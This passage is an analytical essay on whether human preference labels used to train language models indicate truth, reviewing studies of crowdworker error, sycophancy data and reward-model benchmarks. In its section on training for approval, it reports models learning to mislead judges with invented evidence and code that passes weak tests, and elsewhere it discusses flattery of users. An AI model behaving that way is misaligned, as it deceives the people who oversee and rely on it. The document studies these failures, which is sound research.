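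The weights may not be just another matter of taste. A third condolence note might assure the colleague that her mother felt no pain, although the writer doesn't know whether that is true. Some people would think this kind, and others would think it wrong to say without knowing. They are weighing honesty against comfort, and unlike admirers of Turner and Pollock, they would probably expect each other to give reasons. If Smith is right about moral disagreements, some of those reasons might convince any rational person, and then the correct weight wouldn't depend on which annotators the project had hired. If there are no such reasons, "the better note" has no definite meaning here until someone says whose weighing it refers to.

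## What can be inferred about truth from a preference

A person choosing between answers can decide how much truth should count against charm, but not which answer is true. Their choice is still some evidence that the answer is true if people tend to prefer true answers.

Agreement among annotators is a clue that an answer is true, which is weaker than a proof. A valid proof with true premises can't have a false conclusion, but even unanimous annotators can choose a false answer, such as the Mercury one. Their agreement would prove the answer true only with an added premise such as "these annotators never choose a false answer", and that premise fails when both answers are false and the project requires a choice.

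### How much one choice shows

Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, gives the general rule that evidence supports one claim over another when it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the support is. For a choice of A, it is

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(A \text{ chosen} \mid A \text{ is true})}{P(A \text{ chosen} \mid A \text{ is false})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that A is true by this ratio gives the odds after the choice. The choice makes A more likely to be true if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

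Suppose a project collects pairs of answers, A and B, to factual questions. Both answers are true in 30% of the pairs, only A is true in 15%, only B is true in 15%, and neither is true in 40%. When exactly one answer is true, judges pick it 70% of the time. When both or neither are true, judges split evenly between A and B.

Before a judge chooses, A has a 45% chance of being true. Judges choose A in 56.7% of the pairs where it is true and in 44.5% of those where it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.27. A judge's choice of A therefore raises the chance that it is true from 45% to about 51%.

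| What is true | Before any choice | After one judge picks A | After most of a huge panel picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only A | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| Only B | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A is true (first two rows) | 45% | 51% | 60% |

The gain is only six points, even though the judges are right 70% of the time, because their accuracy matters only in the three pairs out of ten where one answer is true and the other false. The chance that both answers are false stays at 40%, because judges choose A from two false answers exactly as often as they choose A overall. If every pair were known to contain exactly one true answer, the same judges' preference for A would raise the chance that A is true from 50% to 70%.

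With other judges, only the 70% changes. If they pick the true answer with probability *q* when exactly one is true, then

$$P(A \text{ is true} \mid A \text{ chosen}) = 0.30 + 0.30\,q$$

If the judge guesses, A's chance of being true stays at 45% after it is chosen. If the judge is perfect, being chosen raises that chance to 60%. On a subject with a popular misconception, judges might choose a true answer over a false one only 30% of the time, and being chosen then lowers A's chance of being true to 39%. So a preference is evidence of truth only where judges choose true answers more often than false ones, and the labels alone don't show where they do.

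### Asking very many judges

Now suppose very many independent judges compare each pair, and the project keeps only the majority verdict. When exactly one answer is true, the majority will almost certainly pick it, as Condorcet's theorem implies. When both or neither are true, one answer still gets slightly more votes by chance. A majority for A therefore raises A's chance of being true to 60% at most, the same as the verdict of one perfect judge. A panel of 11 reaches almost 58%, so most of the possible gain comes from the first 11 judges.

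The project can learn much more by keeping the vote shares. With enough judges, a 70 to 30 split shows that exactly one answer is true, and which one. A vote of 70 out of 100 for A is about 3,700 times as likely when only A is true as when both answers are true or both are false. Small panels are far less informative. If 7 out of 10 judges choose A, the chance that only A is true is just 32%, because two answers that are both true or both false fairly often split 7 to 3 by luck.

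An even split from a huge panel shows that the two answers are either both true or both false, but not which. The chances are 43% that both are true and 57% that both are false. These figures reflect how common each kind of pair was to begin with, and adding judges won't change them.

The calculation also assumes that judges choose based only on truth, but other qualities influence real judges too. If one answer warmly names Mercury as the hottest planet and the other curtly names Mars, 70% of judges might choose Mercury for the answer's tone. The split would look the same as if Mercury were right. To learn about truth, a project would do better to ask judges separately whether each answer is true. If 70% of people accept a true answer and 30% accept a false one, two true answers will get 70% each and two false ones 30% each. This method still fails wherever most people believe something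 false.

### When responses are selected for approval

The 70% in the example applies to judges given a particular set of answers. With different answers, the figure can change even if the judges are just as careful.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers about planets, of which 40 are true and 60 are false. A judge approves 36 of the true answers and 6 false ones that happen to sound expert. Since the judge approves 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 9, and approval raises an answer's chance of being true from 40% to 86%. The developer then discards the rejected answers and shows the judge the remaining 42 again. The judge approves them all, true and false alike, so the ratio is now 1. A second approval from this judge, or from anyone who relies on the same signs, is therefore no reason for more confidence that an answer is true.

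Training also teaches the model to write new answers of the kind that won approval. Both knowing about planets and sounding expert win approval. If sounding expert is easier to learn, the next 100 answers might include only 20 true ones, and the judge might approve 18 of those and 72 of the 80 false ones. Approval would rise from 42% to 90%, while the share of approved answers that are true would fall from 86% to 20%. Approval would also rise if the facts were easier to learn, so a developer who sees only the approvals can't tell which happened.

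Lambert gives a reason to expect this kind of problem, which is that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score amplifies whatever biases the labels contain. An astronomer who relied on different signs could still catch the expert-sounding errors, at least until the developer began training on the astronomer's approvals too. Experiments are needed to measure how far approval and correctness diverge in practice.

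### Truth as what inquiry would agree on

The best reply to the argument so far is that truth and agreement are not so separate. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that by truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". If he was right, truth is defined by eventual agreement, and a large enough collection of preference labels might look like an early approximation of the truth.

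Peirce illustrates what he means by "investigate" with the speed of light. One person measures it from transits of Venus and the apparent shifts of the stars, another from eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the methods of the physicists Fizeau and Foucault. Their results differ at first but converge as each person improves his method. Because the methods have different faults, the best explanation of the agreement is that the results are approaching the true speed. Agreement among annotators often has another explanation, such as a shared liking for friendly answers.

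Peirce did not think that actual agreement was enough to make a claim true, so by his standard a label that every living person endorsed could still be false. He allowed that everyone might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts, and said that even this would not make it the opinion that investigation would reach. In 1908 he wrote that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it must be the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry to its end, not any they actually feel (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, 2019).

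An annotator choosing between two texts has limited time, usually can't propose a third answer, and seldom hears an objection. The choice then stays in the dataset unchanged. Collecting a million of these quick choices doesn't add the steps open to people investigating a question, who can reject both answers, take a measurement, and reopen the question years later when someone finds a fault in the instrument.

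Peirce's earlier essay *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) compares four ways of settling opinion. People can cling to what they already think, accept what an authority tells them, adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", or let their beliefs depend on "some external permanency", meaning something their thinking can't affect. Peirce thought the third way turned inquiry into something like the development of taste, which is "always more or less a matter of fashion". Pooled preferences resemble this third way, and labels given under a company's rule resemble the second. The fourth is the method of science, and Peirce thought it was the only one people could follow wrongly. For example, a state that enforces a doctrine can test its success only against its own opinion, much like designers who check labels against their own gold labels.

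Peirce also observed that some people begin to doubt a belief once they see that something other than the facts caused it. A rater's approval of an answer deserves the same doubt when the model has learned to make its answers pleasing.

Some later pragmatists defined truth in ways that would make preference labels stronger evidence of it. Richard Rorty once described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". Taken literally, that would make a fluent error true for as long as annotators accept it. Critics objected that Rorty's description ties truth to an audience. Hilary Putnam suggested that a statement is true if people would be justified in asserting it under ideal conditions. But he later concluded that nobody could say what those conditions are, or tell when they hold, without relying on the theory in question or on a view from outside every theory.

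Misak, in *Truth and the end of inquiry*, defends what is probably the most plausible version of this view. On this version, a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if people inquired as far as they fruitfully could. Misak offers this as an account of how truth and inquiry are related, not as a definition of truth. One can still ask, as Socrates did about the gods, whether inquirers would conclude that Venus is hotter because it is, or whether it is hotter because they would conclude that. Neither answer makes a preference label better evidence of truth, because both concern where inquiry would end.

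### What can establish correctness

To check whether an answer is correct, we need what Peirce described as something our thinking can't affect. A thermometer on Venus gives the same reading however appealing the Mercury answer is. A reference book is a useful second-hand check if its authors relied on such readings and didn't copy one another. People still have to judge which sources to trust and whether the measurement answers the question.

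In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) accepts a check on an AI agent only if it reads records that the agent can't write. One example is an agent that handles credit and must not record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. A program could easily check the field where the agent records consent. That check might look independent, but it would only confirm what the agent itself wrote.

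Agreement between judges doesn't show that their verdicts are true. Rhodes first tried accepting automated checks that gave the same verdicts as a reference model. Checks that had agreed with the model on one set of cases also tended to agree with it on new ones, with agreement rising from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But this test measured how well a check copied the model, and the share of rules that a fixed check could really settle didn't rise steadily with agreement.

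Some conditions need a judge no matter what the project does. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but somebody has to decide whether a conflict is "material". More detailed instructions may only hide the need for judgment. When Rhodes gave four AI models a more detailed procedure for sorting regulatory conditions into checkable ones and ones needing judgment, all four agreed on 71 conditions that had previously divided them. Their unanimous answers were correct for 57.7% of these, compared with 49.3% for their earlier majority votes, but answering "checkable" every time would have scored 74.6%. The answers used for scoring came from another model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

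Even software tests, which seem more clear-cut because a program either passes or fails, can pass code that doesn't do its job. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, most of which had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had in fact adopted). Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, which is a judgment about quality. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real errors. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without feedback, so the study is weak evidence of what current models can do.

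Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so working code fails, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Rerunning the tests couldn't reveal these problems. People had to judge whether the tests checked the right thing, so OpenAI used AI models to flag suspicious tasks and had five software engineers review each one. A model trained to pass tests that check too little may learn to write incomplete fixes, just as a model trained on approval may learn to sound expert.

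### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A formal proof is the check that depends least on a judge. Mathematicians write the theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. In October 2026, Axiom Math published such a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. AI agents directed by Axiom produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

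The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the company's team found another approach. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Experts had accepted both, and their acceptance was good evidence that the theorem was true, but it was not a proof.

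Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious way to write the theorem in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it could pass.

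The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026 the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no family. The author thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could make the statement provable but weaker than the one mathematicians wanted, so someone still has to read the definitions.

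Sometimes the gap is easier to see. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. Lean has confirmed the corollary, but anyone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true has to check the rest of the argument another way.

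## Experiments that compare approval with correctness

To measure how far approval and correctness diverge, researchers need to record whether people like or accept each response and also judge that response by a standard those people can't influence, such as an answer key or a slower, more careful check.

### Errors that readers overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations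 of material the user had supplied lowered it much less.

This could mean that people care little about facts, but it is at least as likely that they missed the errors. Finding a false statement takes much more work than noticing a refusal, and only the people marking errors were told to look things up. Even they agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

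In a second experiment, the researchers changed the tone of the responses. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors at these rates:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
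| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found the most errors in them. This effect would make crowdworkers more likely to miss the error in an answer that confidently names Mercury as the hottest planet than in one that says "I think it might be Mercury."

The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they checked only 300 responses across five styles, or about 60 per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore about two responses. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large to explain this way.

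Asking people whether a response is true, instead of which response they prefer, doesn't completely separate correctness from approval. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the change of prompt hadn't altered the facts in them. A poor overall impression of a response seems to have affected how they judged its facts.

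### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on approval, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

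The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This shortcut matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but the programming model never learned directly from human preferences.

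People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
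| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, people ended up wrong more than half the time.

The change came from answers that were harder to judge, not from carelessness. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued consistently and backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained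 model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The person judging them accepted the trained model's program because it passed every test that person had written, and the untrained model's program failed the first one.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, so the earlier failure wasn't simply due to a broken training method. The number of wrong answers people accepted also rose far less than before. But approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had become better at picking answers but not at explaining them, and many people said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval would have chosen the ones whose correctness had hardly improved.

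### Small models and hurried judges

This experiment made errors easy to miss. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which nobody can read carefully in three minutes, so people had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. With an hour per question, they would surely have caught more errors. But many preference labels come from people who spend even less time, and Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous voters may take only about a minute.

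The models were also small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. A model with little room to improve at a task can raise its approval mainly by becoming more persuasive, while a stronger model might do so by being right more often. Developers can also now train on checkable answers in mathematics and code, much as in the control. So we can't assume that RLHF would leave a current model's correctness unchanged.

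The rise in accepted errors seems more likely to carry over, because selecting for approval favours the errors that judges miss, even in a model that is good at the task. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. This is only an argument, though. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models and better-equipped judges to measure how large the effect is today.

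### Whether people reward flattery

A response can win approval by agreeing with the user, as well as by sounding confident. A common explanation for flattering chatbots is that annotators prefer to be told they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested this explanation on three large sets of preference labels.

Agreement is no fault when the user is right. If someone says that Venus is the hottest planet, a good chatbot agrees, and people who choose that response may simply like accuracy. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, find the claims in each user's message and judge whether they were valid. It then graded how far each response agreed, on seven steps from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each dataset they calculated

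$$\text{gap} = P(\text{chosen response agrees more}) - P(\text{chosen response agrees less})$$

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In other words, when two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. That is a fairly weak preference. The results for particular kinds of claim are more revealing:

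| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | -3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for responses that agree with the user shrinks from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, it becomes slightly negative on invalid claims. If annotators in general rewarded flattery, this preference should be large in every dataset when the user is wrong. Much of the preference for agreement in these two datasets could therefore be a preference for correct responses.

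Chatbot Arena fits the flattery explanation much better. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is where agreement is least deserved. Arena votes on moral claims are a poor match for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of the preference for validation as "weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate". But when users with an invalid claim had shown that they were open to criticism, the gap was -3.5 points, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

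### Wrongful agreement and wrongful challenge

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and challenge a user who is right. The researchers counted both mistakes. Their figures give the following shares for pairs in which only one of the two responses made the mistake:

| Dataset | Chose the response that wrongly agreed | Chose the response that wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
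| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

If voters cared only about accuracy, both columns would be well below 50%. If they cared only about agreement, wrongful agreement should attract them about as strongly as wrongful challenge repels them, but in Arena wrongful challenge repels them much more. One explanation is that voters like both accuracy and agreement. A chatbot that wrongly challenges them offers neither, while one that wrongly agrees offers agreement without accuracy, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

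When both kinds of mistake are counted together, people chose the response that handled the user's claim properly between 50% and 54% of the time, depending on the dataset, which is hardly better than chance. This is fairly direct evidence about Arena votes, but it covers only how a response treats the user's claims, not whether the rest of the response is accurate. For example, a response that agrees with the user's claim about Venus and then gets the planet's temperature wrong would count as handling the claim properly.

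### How far to trust the grader

These results depend on how a language model graded validity. To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict in 92% of cases. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement and the majority didn't, so it seems too strict. It also matched the agreed verdict on 93% of 99 further examples, which five experts labelled and which were kept out of the grader's instructions.

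Other language models agreed with the original grader much less often. The researchers regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Arena pairs with two more models. Any two of the three graders gave the same answer on whether one response was more agreeable, and which one, only 54–61% of the time. The overall gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders, ranging from 8.6 to 10.2 points in Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

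So the direction of the overall gaps is fairly secure, but the results for particular kinds of claim are less so, because the researchers don't report this check for them. The 23.4 points on invalid moral claims come from a single grader. The categories are also rough, because messages contained two or more claims on average and the researchers classified each message by its least valid claim. People may therefore have voted for a response because it agreed with something true in the same message. If the grader's errors are random, they also make real preferences look weaker than they are, which may partly explain the 50–54% range.

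### Why the datasets differ

The contrast between Arena and Community Alignment suggests that a label depends on how a project collects it. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend is often defending their own conduct, and may be hurt to be told they were wrong. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request, which is less personal. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a project about differences in values. They compared four responses at a time, perhaps with more attention to other points of view.

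But the projects also differed in their people, messages and responses, not just their procedure. The two responses in an Arena pair usually come from different models, while those in most Community Alignment pairs were equally agreeable, which leaves less room for any gap. Results also varied within Community Alignment. Its American annotators favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points and opposed agreement with contested claims about the user's own character or abilities by 14.2 points. These figures come from only about 125 and 89 choices, since each choice among four responses counts as three comparisons.

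To isolate the effect of procedure, researchers would have to show the same pairs to similar people under each set of conditions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did roughly this with their driving game, and the training they gave people clearly changed their choices. Procedure probably affects judgments about flattery too, but the Meta study doesn't show by how much.

The study also doesn't show what a model would learn from these labels, because the researchers didn't train one on them. They point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even when a user is wrong.

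Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, the judge used one set of criteria emphasising the value and another emphasising its opposite. The criteria for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases after training on the emphasising criteria, compared with 36.9% after training on the opposite ones. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The result still shows that a judge can follow its instructions and push a model away from correctness.

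### Reward models scored on preference and correctness

Another approach tests whether the reward models that best predict people's choices also recognise correct answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE, a benchmark that tests each ability separately. The preference part contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes. For the correctness part, language models answered 2,555 questions from existing tests, 32 times each. A reward model then has to pick the correct answer from pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, so style is less of a clue to which is correct than it would be if they came from different models.

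In the original results, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct answer in 79% of pairs in mathematics but only 59% in graduate-level science. Some reward models did worse than chance on programming; one picked the working program 44% of the time. A baseline that favours longer responses was right 31% of the time, so the longer program on this test was usually the wrong one.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues list PPE scores for 21 reward models and AI judges. In their figures, the scores for predicting human votes and for recognising correct answers have a correlation of 0.78, but this depends on four models. Without the three best at predicting votes and the worst, the correlation falls to about 0.05. Correlations usually shrink when the extremes are removed, though seldom by so much. A developer who knew only how well two middling reward models predict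 votes would learn almost nothing about how well they recognise correct answers.

The best model on the list, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), predicts 70.6% of the Arena votes and picks 75.1% of the correct answers. It was trained on a large body of preference data that people and AI models curated together, so a model trained on preferences can also recognise correct answers. However, a reward model is built from a language model that can already answer many mathematics and science questions, so a high score doesn't show that it learned from the labels which answers were correct. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because voters disagree with one another and no model could predict every vote.

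A model can rank high at predicting human preferences but much lower at judging correctness. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was second-best at predicting Arena votes, with 67.7%. On JudgeBench, another benchmark that focuses on correctness, it scored 59.8%, and 13 of the other 20 models did better.

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a reward model's reasoning affects its ability to judge preference and correctness. They trained one model to compare responses on many criteria, such as clarity and tone, and another to solve the problem itself before judging the responses. They then sorted the questions from five benchmarks by whether they tested preference or correctness.

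| Reward model | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| *After learning from examples* | | |
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Many criteria | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Solving first | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| *After further reinforcement learning* | | |
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Many criteria | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Solving first | 71.0% | 77.7% |

In the first half of the table, each style helps with one kind of question and hurts with the other, as the researchers conclude, although the differences are small. After reinforcement learning, however, the model that solved problems first did as well on preference as the one that used many criteria, and six points better on correctness. So working out the answer need not make a judge worse at predicting what people like. Considering many qualities does seem to distract a judge from whether the answer is right. That may also happen to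 human annotators, though this experiment didn't test them.

Newer models score much higher on some of these benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.8% on RM-Bench, which includes both kinds of question, but 76.4% on PPE. Part of the difference may come from the Arena votes in PPE, which are harder to predict than an answer key. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that once a reward model is reasonably good, a higher score brings little further improvement in the models trained with it. When the reward model had a different starting point from the model being trained, the top-scoring ones often didn't help at all.

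### What the judges could check

Preference follows correctness most closely when judges have the knowledge and time to recognise a mistake. Arena voters rejected chatbots' mistaken challenges to users about three times out of four, perhaps partly because users often know whether they are right about their own work or circumstances. Someone who has written a working program can tell that a chatbot's complaint about it is mistaken, but may be unable to notice when a chatbot wrongly confirms something they already believe.

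Before the models were trained, the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment misjudged 31% of programs, while the readers misjudged more than 40% of reading answers. The tasks and people differed, but the students had the advantage of being able to run each program and see what it did. This advantage shrank once the models had learned to pass simple tests. When the models were instead rewarded for passing every official test, people's confidence in the programs became a better guide to whether the programs worked.

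The reading task also shows that access to the evidence isn't enough. Everyone had the passage on screen and could in principle have checked every quotation, but they didn't have time to find the relevant paragraph and see whether it supported the argument. An annotator deciding between the Venus and Mercury answers can check them more easily, because a quick search gives the temperatures of both planets.
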